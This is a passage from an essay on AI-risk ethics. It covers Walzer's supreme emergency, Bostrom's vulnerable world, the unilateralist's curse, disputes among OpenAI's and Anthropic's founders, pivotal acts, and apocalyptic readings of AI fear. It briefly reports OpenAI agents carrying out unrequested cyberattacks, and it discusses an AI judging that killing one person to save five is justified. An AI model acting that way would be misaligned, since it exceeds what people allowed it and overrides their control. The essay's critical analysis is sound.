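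In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that armies must not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He had in mind Britain in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed close and the British had almost no way of attacking Germany except with bombers. Walzer hesitantly accepted the bombing of German cities during that period. He rejected the bombing that continued after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, when most of the German civilians killed in the raids died.

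Walzer restricted the exception to cases where a community faces "communal death" in a later essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. He also thought that leaders who use the exception still act immorally. Leaders who believe this have the same reason to stop early as Berlin's ruler who admits that he is taking liberty away.

Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, considers the exception unnecessary because the ordinary rules already allow leaders in great danger to take bigger risks with enemy civilians' lives, as long as they aim at military targets. The philosopher Igor Primoratz finds Walzer's view too vague and proposes a much stricter test, "moral disaster", which would almost never permit the deliberate killing of civilians. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the question of whether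 a country's enemies could claim the exception too. A German minister in early 1945 could have said, with some truth, that his state was about to be destroyed.

Walzer's exception stays small mainly because the danger has to be imminent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason for not waiting that long in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it was only luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

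His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment.

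To stop them all, a state would have to watch everybody. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their necks. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

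Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Bostrom therefore argues that governments might have to build it before they know which threat they will need it for. Walzer's leaders had to wait until the danger was imminent, whereas Bostrom's argument could let governments keep emergency powers ready indefinitely without an emergency. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

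Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He treats his hypothesis as an open question, leaves others to weigh most of the arguments against surveillance, and suggests starting with measures such as background checks in some biology laboratories, which Popper would have had little objection to. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is reassuring only if using the weapon takes a large team rather than one person at home.

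### Eighty million lives

Bostrom remarks that the case for surveillance and global governance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that his hypothesis is true. This is expected-value reasoning, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Suppose an action would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 per cent to 9. It would have a 1 per cent chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, which is worth 80 million expected lives, and would otherwise make no difference to whether humanity survived. Hardly anything else a person could do would be worth as much, so he may feel entitled to override almost anybody who gets in his way.

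The calculation so far assumes that he is right about what his action will do. Let q be the chance that he is right, and suppose that if he is wrong, his action raises the risk by one percentage point instead of cutting it. He then has a chance q of saving 80 million expected lives and a chance 1 − q of losing as many. The value of acting is 80 million × q − 80 million × (1 − q), or 80 million × (2q − 1).

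| Chance that the judgment is sound (q) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 64 million |
| 0.6 | 16 million |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −16 million |

If he is more likely to be wrong than right, he should do nothing, however terrible the danger is. Adding future generations to the calculation doesn't change this, because it multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss by the same number.

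It does change what he may think he can do to people along the way. If q is 0.6, he could kill 15 million people for certain and still come out ahead by this arithmetic. If he also counts a thousand future people for each person now alive, the action is worth 16 billion lives, twice the number of people now alive. Like the ruler who would kill 300,000 people to make millions happy, he needs a limit on what he may do as well as doubts about his judgment. Popper's ban on sacrificing one generation for the sake of later ones would be such a limit, and so would Walzer's narrow exception.

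The break-even point is one half only if a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good. If a mistake would do twice as much harm, q has to be above two-thirds. If a mistake would only waste some money, even a small chance of success may be enough. When someone who fears a pandemic campaigns for better ventilation in hospitals, being wrong would do little harm. Suspending elections for the same reason is much riskier, because it would remove the usual way of correcting the mistake.

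### What could tell him the value of q?

The actor's confidence is a poor substitute for q, partly because several things have to go right. The danger must be real, his remedy must reduce it, and other people's reactions must not make matters worse. Suppose he is 75 per cent sure of each condition, the conditions are independent, and the action does harm if any of them fails. Then q is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42, so the action is more likely than not to do harm, and the expected loss is 12.5 million lives.

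The best evidence would be a record of similar judgments. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few years we know how far to trust her. No one has a record like this for preventing human extinction. Even a success would be hard to recognise, because an averted disaster looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen. Jonas thought this made it unjust to mock the alarmists later. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him as writing that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming". He was right, but giving the alarmists credit would be equally unwarranted.

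In a 1947 address, Popper warned that the new weapons might destroy civilization within the first decade after the war. When he reprinted the address, he added a note that he would now change only one word, "first" to "second". Civilization survived the second decade too, and we still can't tell whether he was too pessimistic or the world was lucky.

After decades of study, historians and political scientists still disagree about how likely the Cold War was to end in nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it. He also cites prominent scholars, among them Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the probability was always very low. We should not expect experts to agree on how likely a future catastrophe is when they still disagree this much about a danger that is largely past.

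Technical calculations can go wrong too. In 1946, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear explosion to set fire to the atmosphere, but they recommended further work because their argument was complex and they had few experiments to rely on. They were right, but in 1954 the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

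An actor who wants to estimate q usually has only indirect evidence. He can check how well he has predicted smaller developments in the same field, and whether experts who don't share his assumptions think his plan would work. He can sometimes try part of the plan on a small scale. He should also consider how others with similar intentions have done. *Managing risks while trying to do good* suggests that people trying to do good have caused more harm than one might expect, partly because others praise them for trying before anyone has seen the consequences. This is an impression rather than a statistic, but Robespierre and Buonarroti's friends fit it.

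The obvious reply is that doing nothing can be catastrophic too. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, doing nothing means 800 million expected deaths, which are just as bad if nobody intended them. That is a powerful reason to look for something that works, but it isn't evidence that a particular drastic action would work. A frightened person can easily confuse the two. They usually also have other options, such as publishing their reasons or persuading a government, that would do much less harm if they were wrong.

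### When several people could act

The actor should doubt his judgment even more if other people could have done the same thing and decided against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members are unbiased and want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the action would do good, so the member who overestimates it most decides for the whole group.

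If five independent actors each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore 41 per cent. With twenty actors, it is 88 per cent. In general, if N actors each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

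In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He told nobody, because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Other physicists had probably seen the same possibility and kept quiet, but one disclosure was enough to start the work. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

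The same thing happens at auctions. The company that wins the rights to an oil field is often the one that most overestimated the oil, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that, before acting, a person imagine he is the only member of the group who favors acting and ask whether he would still trust his estimate. In one version of their model, each member of a group of four should require nearly twice the apparent benefit before acting that each member of a group of two should.

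They also propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should share their information if they can, or defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, even if they still disagree in private. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about recombinant DNA agreed to stop certain experiments until they could discuss the risks, and the moratorium held until a conference the next year produced guidelines. Condorcet's theorem implies that a vote can help enormously when mistakes are independent. In the example with five actors, the chance that at least three wrongly favour the harmful act is less than 1 per cent, compared with a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. A vote helps much less if all five have read the same books, as it did when the villagers voted with their parties.

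The best objection is that societies have often needed people who would not conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and his colleagues themselves could not show that conformity would have improved the past. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a little rashness helped them.

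Arithmetic can also support the objection. Suppose that an action is needed to prevent a disaster, but each of the five actors has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising this. There is an 83 per cent chance that somebody will act if anyone may act alone, but only a 16 per cent chance that a majority will vote to act. Conformity therefore helps prevent tempting mistakes, but it also makes the group less likely to respond to a danger that few can see. Nobody in the group can be sure which situation they are in, although the lone actor will tend to think the danger is real.

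Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies to people who can block something. A single permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others think would help. A group that used powerful AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would also be imposing a veto, and AI safety researchers would call this a form of "pivotal act". The more people who can impose a veto, the more likely it is that one of them will do so wrongly.

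### Distrusting one's own reasons

The unilateralist's curse can affect even people who have no bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings that advanced AI could kill everyone, has argued that humans are biased towards taking power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggested that our ancestors often overthrew corrupt leaders in the sincere belief that they would do better, then took the same advantages for themselves and left more descendants. If so, people will tend to feel that everybody would be better off with them in charge, whether or not that is true. He compared this to running on "corrupted hardware".

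Yudkowsky concluded that people should follow the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe", and a similar rule against murder. He considered limiting the first rule to cases where seizing power only *seems* good for the tribe, but expected people to reply that in their case it really was. He still judged actions by their consequences, but thought these would be better if people obeyed the rules than if they reasoned about each case. Someone who accepts this can fear extinction from AI and still reject the charge that he ought logically to use force.

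Philosophers ask whether one should push an innocent man in front of a train to save five others, when nothing else could save them. Yudkowsky imagined replying that no human being could be as certain of the facts as the question requires, but he thought this was a dodge because people do face such choices. Having any legal system, for instance, means accepting that some innocent people will be jailed in order to catch the guilty.

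His evolutionary story is speculative, and the essay offers little evidence for it, but the history of revolutions supports much the same conclusion. He also made an exception for a well-designed AI. He expected it to have no inherited taste for power, so it might be right to sacrifice one person for five. This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because the humans who designed the AI and decided that it was trustworthy would be running on the same corrupted hardware.

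A more serious objection is that obeying a rule against murder can lead to more deaths. In November 1939 a German carpenter, Georg Elser, planted a bomb in a Munich beer hall where Hitler was speaking. Hitler left about thirteen minutes before it went off, and it killed eight people. Elser, who had acted alone, told the police that he wanted to prevent greater bloodshed, which a utopian might also have said. Many Germans now honour him, and it is hard to wish that he had obeyed the rule. But he didn't need a theory of the future to know that Hitler was dangerous, since Germany had invaded Poland two months earlier, and he had no plan to govern anybody. He broke the rule against murder but not Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power.

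Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worries less about power than about the attempt to do as much good as possible. He was writing about effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of helping others, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022). Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a bad idea unless one has chosen exactly the right thing. Effective altruists can't define or measure the good they want to maximise, and they disagree about it. Some think that the more people there are in the distant future the better, while others think almost the opposite.

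Karnofsky thought that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve, and he was particularly worried about honesty. Suppose that 80 per cent of a movement's members think that doing the most good requires them to keep their promises, and 20 per cent think it sometimes requires them to lie. The movement would then contain an unusual number of liars, and honesty might stop working so well for the majority too. Lying destroys trust, so the 20 per cent may simply be wrong about what does the most good. Karnofsky agreed that they probably are, but doubted that anyone could prove it convincingly enough to restrain them.

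A reader objected in a comment on the essay that the stronger pressures are towards moderation, since most people want to be liked and to live a normal life. Moderation can also lead to deaths. A foundation that spends half its money on a worthy local museum because it distrusts maximising may fail to save thousands of people, and nobody will blame it. Extinction is an even harder case for Karnofsky, because most people agree that it would be bad even if they agree on little else. But they can still disagree about whether to lie, spy or break a promise to prevent it.

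Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers, and he credited their good judgment and mixed values rather than their ideas. Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed amid a huge fraud. Karnofsky later said that if he rewrote the essay, he would make that part less reassuring.

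## Do people working on AI safety believe that only they can prevent catastrophe?

Some founders of the leading AI companies came close to believing this, and a few researchers have argued that one group might have to stop everyone else by force. But in 2026 many people at the same companies asked governments and competitors to share the job. Admirers and critics alike often run four claims together:

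1. The danger is grave.
2. We see it more clearly than other people do.
3. We must build the technology ourselves before somebody worse does.
4. We may act without other people's consent.

An engineer might be sure that an old dam is about to burst, think the mayor too ignorant to see why, and still only write him letters. She might also believe that her own firm must build the replacement, because its only competitor uses cheap concrete. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether she believed this or just wanted the money. If she opens the sluices one night and floods the farms downstream, because the farmers would never have agreed to it, she has acted on the last claim, that she may do this without their consent.

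AI safety actors mostly agree that the danger is grave. They differ a good deal over the rest.

### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

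Altman claimed only that somebody else would be better than Google, which is a much weaker claim than that only his own group would do. He also wrote that the new project would obey and support regulation. But a month later he suggested that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and that five unelected people, including himself and Musk, should decide what that meant when it was unclear.

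Musk seems to have been more frightened of DeepMind than Altman was. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as writing that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

According to OpenAI's own timeline, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They began to discuss a for-profit company and who would control it. On 20 September two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* reports that they told Musk the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what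 people can). Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they did not want a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

Sutskever and Brockman thought Musk might keep control even if he sincerely meant at the time to give it up, so the company's structure should not let him. This is a much better argument than anything Robespierre said about revolutionary government falling into impure hands, because it does not depend on whether Musk was a good man. But the four men were arguing about how to divide control among themselves, not about how much anyone else should have.

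Musk later sued, accusing the others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. The founders' private papers, including Brockman's journal, became evidence in the case, which went to trial in 2026. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accuses Musk of quoting the journal selectively, and maintains that he agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017 and that the talks ended when the others refused to give him full control. The papers are better evidence of what the founders believed than a mission statement would be, because the founders did not write them for the public. However, people trying to win a lawsuit chose which passages to emphasise.

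A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* suggests that men like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it far better than anyone else. On this view, Musk would have found fault with some other competitor if he hadn't had Google to object to. This resembles Kruglanski's account of extremists, in which the need to matter comes before the cause.

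In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Someone who thought only OpenAI could save the world would not have made this promise, though OpenAI would have decided which projects qualified.

### Anthropic's bet

Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Anthropic thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway. The constitution it wrote for its Claude models calls this "a calculated bet". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits, such as cures for diseases, or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei wanted to show that a careful company could also make money, so that other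 companies would have a reason to be careful.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic can get its competitors interested in its responsible practices. He says that many of the people Anthropic hires turned down competitors because of one of these practices, and he asks them to tell those competitors why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

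Amodei therefore claims that the risk is lower with Anthropic than without it. This is not a belief that only Anthropic can prevent catastrophe, since the plan works only if competitors copy Anthropic and become safer too. He does hold something like the third claim about countries, because he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

Even the modest version is hard to check. Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has reduced the danger only if the benefit of the Race to the Top outweighs the harm of speeding up the field, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to find out. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

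Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, is not convinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that the company is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well as racing to the top, and that it draws its competitors into both races. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

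In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, compares the race to build AGI to the Manhattan Project. He grants that there were plausible arguments for joining that project, and even for using the bomb on Japan, as ways of preventing something worse. He thinks someone making such an argument today cannot easily tell whether racing is the best course or "a hubristic self-delusion". He would rather follow principles that limit the harm if he is wrong.

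Amodei shares some of this worry about his own industry. In January 2026 he named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres and the expertise and may be able to influence many millions of users. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as calling this "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company. People who are sure of their own virtue don't usually list themselves among the dangers, though he lost little by admitting this.

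### One act to stop everyone else

None of these founders proposed to attack a competitor. Yudkowsky came closer to the fourth claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, where he argued that the first group to build an AGI it could control would have to perform a pivotal act, or another group would soon build one that killed everybody. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He said he did not advocate this and meant only to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be. He also thought that nobody was close to building an AI that could do such a thing safely.

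Some of Yudkowsky's readers deny that a pivotal act amounts to taking over the world, because it could leave governments and laws in place. Others reply that governments would try to stop a private group that was destroying other people's computers, so the group would need to be able to defeat them. Their reply seems right. A pivotal act also seems incompatible with Yudkowsky's old rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe, unless it falls under the exception he made for a well-designed AI.

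The AI researcher Andrew Critch thought that even planning a "pivotal act" would do harm. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) describes a hypothetical organisation that intends to shut down every other AGI project by hacking, sabotage or threats. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and outsiders would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, staff would know one another less well, and a newcomer who questioned the plan might look like a traitor. If the organisation ever got its powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could shut it down. Competitors who heard of the plan would be frightened and take more risks to win.

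These are predictions, and Critch gives no examples. But the Jacobins had a similar experience with colleagues who disagreed with them, and they too felt they had to act before their enemies did.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one. But he rejects the assumption that the first group must therefore stop them on its own. He argues that long before the group had AGI, it would probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those people could then help regulate the technology. Critch even thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to plan this. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, written two months later,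 he suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together, which would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

One reader answered that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions. The reader agreed with Critch about the drawbacks of advocating aggressive action, but argued that calling dangerous AI the United Nations' job to stop does little good if nobody can get the United Nations to care. Another reader thought that supporters might admit a pivotal act would probably fail, but think regulation is even more likely to fail.

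Critch's recollections of conversations can show that some people held the fourth claim, but not how common they were. He had heard the argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people and had met at least a dozen who, when he pressed them, turned out not to be joking. He did not think they were a majority of the effective altruists and others he was writing for, and he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share their view. An anonymous survey about illegal or unilateral action would be much better evidence, provided people answered honestly.

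### Seeking power for good reasons

People can also try to control events in legal ways. Richard Ngo, then working at OpenAI, thought the AI safety community did this more than most advocacy groups. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples are raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, giving jobs and grants to people who share its worries, keeping research secret, and recruiting students.

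Ngo gives three reasons why the AI safety community seeks power, and he doesn't think that seeking it makes the community selfish or even mistaken. Members judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. They feel unusual urgency, since many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. And they have concentrated on winning over elites rather than the public. But outsiders can't easily tell people who want power to save the world from people who just want power, so they resist both. Ngo thinks this explains some of the criticism of billionaire donors and of companies that refuse to release their models.

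He later added that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* that things go well will want to control anybody who might spoil the plan. Their attempts at control provoke resistance, which makes them more worried, so they seek more control. He thought this point might matter more than the rest, and advised them to think of their work as a contribution that will help if the wider world cooperates. On his account, sole-saviour belief might lead to coercion even if the believer doesn't expect a perfect society and isn't very sure of himself.

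Some readers found it odd that Ngo had said so little about his employer, which was trying to build the most powerful technology in history while many of the people he was criticising were trying to stop it. He replied that everyone already knew companies sought power. Another reader asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society had been less power-seeking. Ngo said he had compared the community with most advocacy groups, not all of them, but he had no measurements either.

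A better objection is that a campaigner who persuades the US government to stop dangerous AI projects makes the government more powerful but gains hardly any power personally. Ngo answered that most proposals for regulating AI would let people from the safety community decide which models companies may release. That may be true of some proposals, but people appointed by a legislature can be overruled or dismissed, unlike a group that has melted the world's chips.

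### The proposals of 2026

The strongest evidence that people working on AI safety do not generally believe that only they can prevent catastrophe comes from staff at AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

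The employees who signed the letter reasoned that no single group could make the outcome safe. That is almost the opposite of Altman's argument in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, so a better group should build it first. The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself, and we can't infer from the letter what the employees who did not sign believe.

Amodei had already called for "more serious and binding regulation" in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he thought the companies also had to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later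 ones.

In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how soon a new model could help build the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days and that he would let the government block training or releases. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

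Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, 30 November. They want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control. Their warning fits Berlin's view that people could lose their freedom even to a ruler who really did know what was good for them.

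These proposals are hard to reconcile with the belief that one's own company must win or may do as it likes. They are consistent with the second claim, because people who ask a government for limits can still think they understand the danger better than the government does.

Meanwhile, the companies kept building. By Berlin's definition, a company that trains a powerful model isn't coercing anybody, but it exposes people to a risk that it calls grave itself, and most of them have never been asked whether they accept it. In this weaker form, the fourth claim extends well beyond Critch's dozen. Someone who would never coerce others may still help build powerful models while warning officials about the dangers.

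Some critics accept the need for limits but object to the companies' role in setting them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and says in his subtitle that Amodei is not the person to set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

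### Conviction or business?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the companies want to shape the rules for their own benefit, and he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Audits and assessments cost about the same however large a company is, so the big laboratories can afford them and startups can't. In October he had made a similar complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system, and so would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

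Anthropic had commercial reasons to like a slower race. Karpf points out that in September it was winning, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei almost says this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Amodei answers the accusation by saying that Anthropic has supported regulation for years, even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and has tried to put prudence before profit. The details of his plan are more persuasive. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have obeyed the law. A company that only wanted to keep out startups would have little reason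 to ask for either, since lawsuits threaten a rich defendant more than a poor one. VandeHei and Allen also report that Anthropic delayed training its next model, though only by six weeks.

People can support the same rule out of conviction or commercial interest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both gained when a town banned Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the legal shops were shut. An AI company can have both motives, and its managers may not know which influences them more. The 2017 emails suggest that Sutskever and Brockman already had trouble telling what motivated Altman.

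The best evidence would come from cases where conviction and profit clearly conflict. VandeHei and Allen report that the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay brought no new laws or real enforcement, so the companies have not yet had to follow the rules they asked for. Sacks's explanation also applies only to people with something to sell. Yudkowsky had no product to protect when he wrote about burning GPUs, and most of the campaigners who want to stop the companies altogether have none either. Critics who accept that these people are sincere have looked for another explanation, and many have compared the fear of AI to a religion.

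## Is AI risk advocacy a form of apocalyptic thinking?

Much AI risk advocacy is apocalyptic, if that means believing that history is close to a final crisis that will destroy or transform the world. But people who call the fear of AI a religion usually also suggest that the fearful expect some kind of salvation and that no evidence could change their minds. That describes some AI risk advocates but plainly not all of them, and it is often a better description of people who expect AI to bring about a paradise.

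### What scholars of religion look for

The usual checklist comes from the British historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval Christians who expected a perfect kingdom on earth in their own lifetimes. According to the British Academy's *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009), he traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists back to medieval heresies, so he was working on much the same problem as Talmon. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), Cohn called a movement millenarian if it expected a salvation that was:

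- collective, so that the faithful would enjoy it as a group
- terrestrial, on this earth and not in heaven
- imminent, coming both soon and suddenly
- total, bringing perfection and not just improvement
- miraculous, with help from supernatural powers

Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, notes that the word strictly refers to the thousand-year kingdom of the saints in the Book of Revelation, and that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice. Cohn's last criterion would exclude AI risk advocates, since they expect machines rather than miracles to bring the change. But CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) describes an influential later definition by Catherine Wessinger that includes secular cases, notably groups waiting for visitors from space to change the world. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik describes "avertive apocalypticism", the belief that the end is coming but that people can prevent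 it if they act in time. This belief is much closer to AI risk advocacy than the beliefs of Cohn's medieval movements, whose members wanted the great day to come.

### Critics who agree about little else

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared ideas about AI to apocalyptic religion before most people had heard of AI risk. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) describes how early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt alienated in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same themes in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) explains that these writers see the body as a hindrance to the mind. They expect people to upload their minds into machines and live for ever as software, and future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating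 them in enough detail. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest".

But Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists. Moravec thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would soon stop making it. Geraci's argument is therefore about people who look forward to superintelligent machines, and it applies less directly to people who fear them. He also left open whether the predictions were accurate. He wanted the public to notice the religious hopes in them and to realise that other stories were possible. He noted that in Japan, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when a factory installed its first robots, and the workers brought flowers.

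Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, extended the comparison to people who fear AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are mostly about using technology to surpass present-day humans and spread into space. The other three are about reasoning well, doing as much good as possible, and giving great weight to the distant future.

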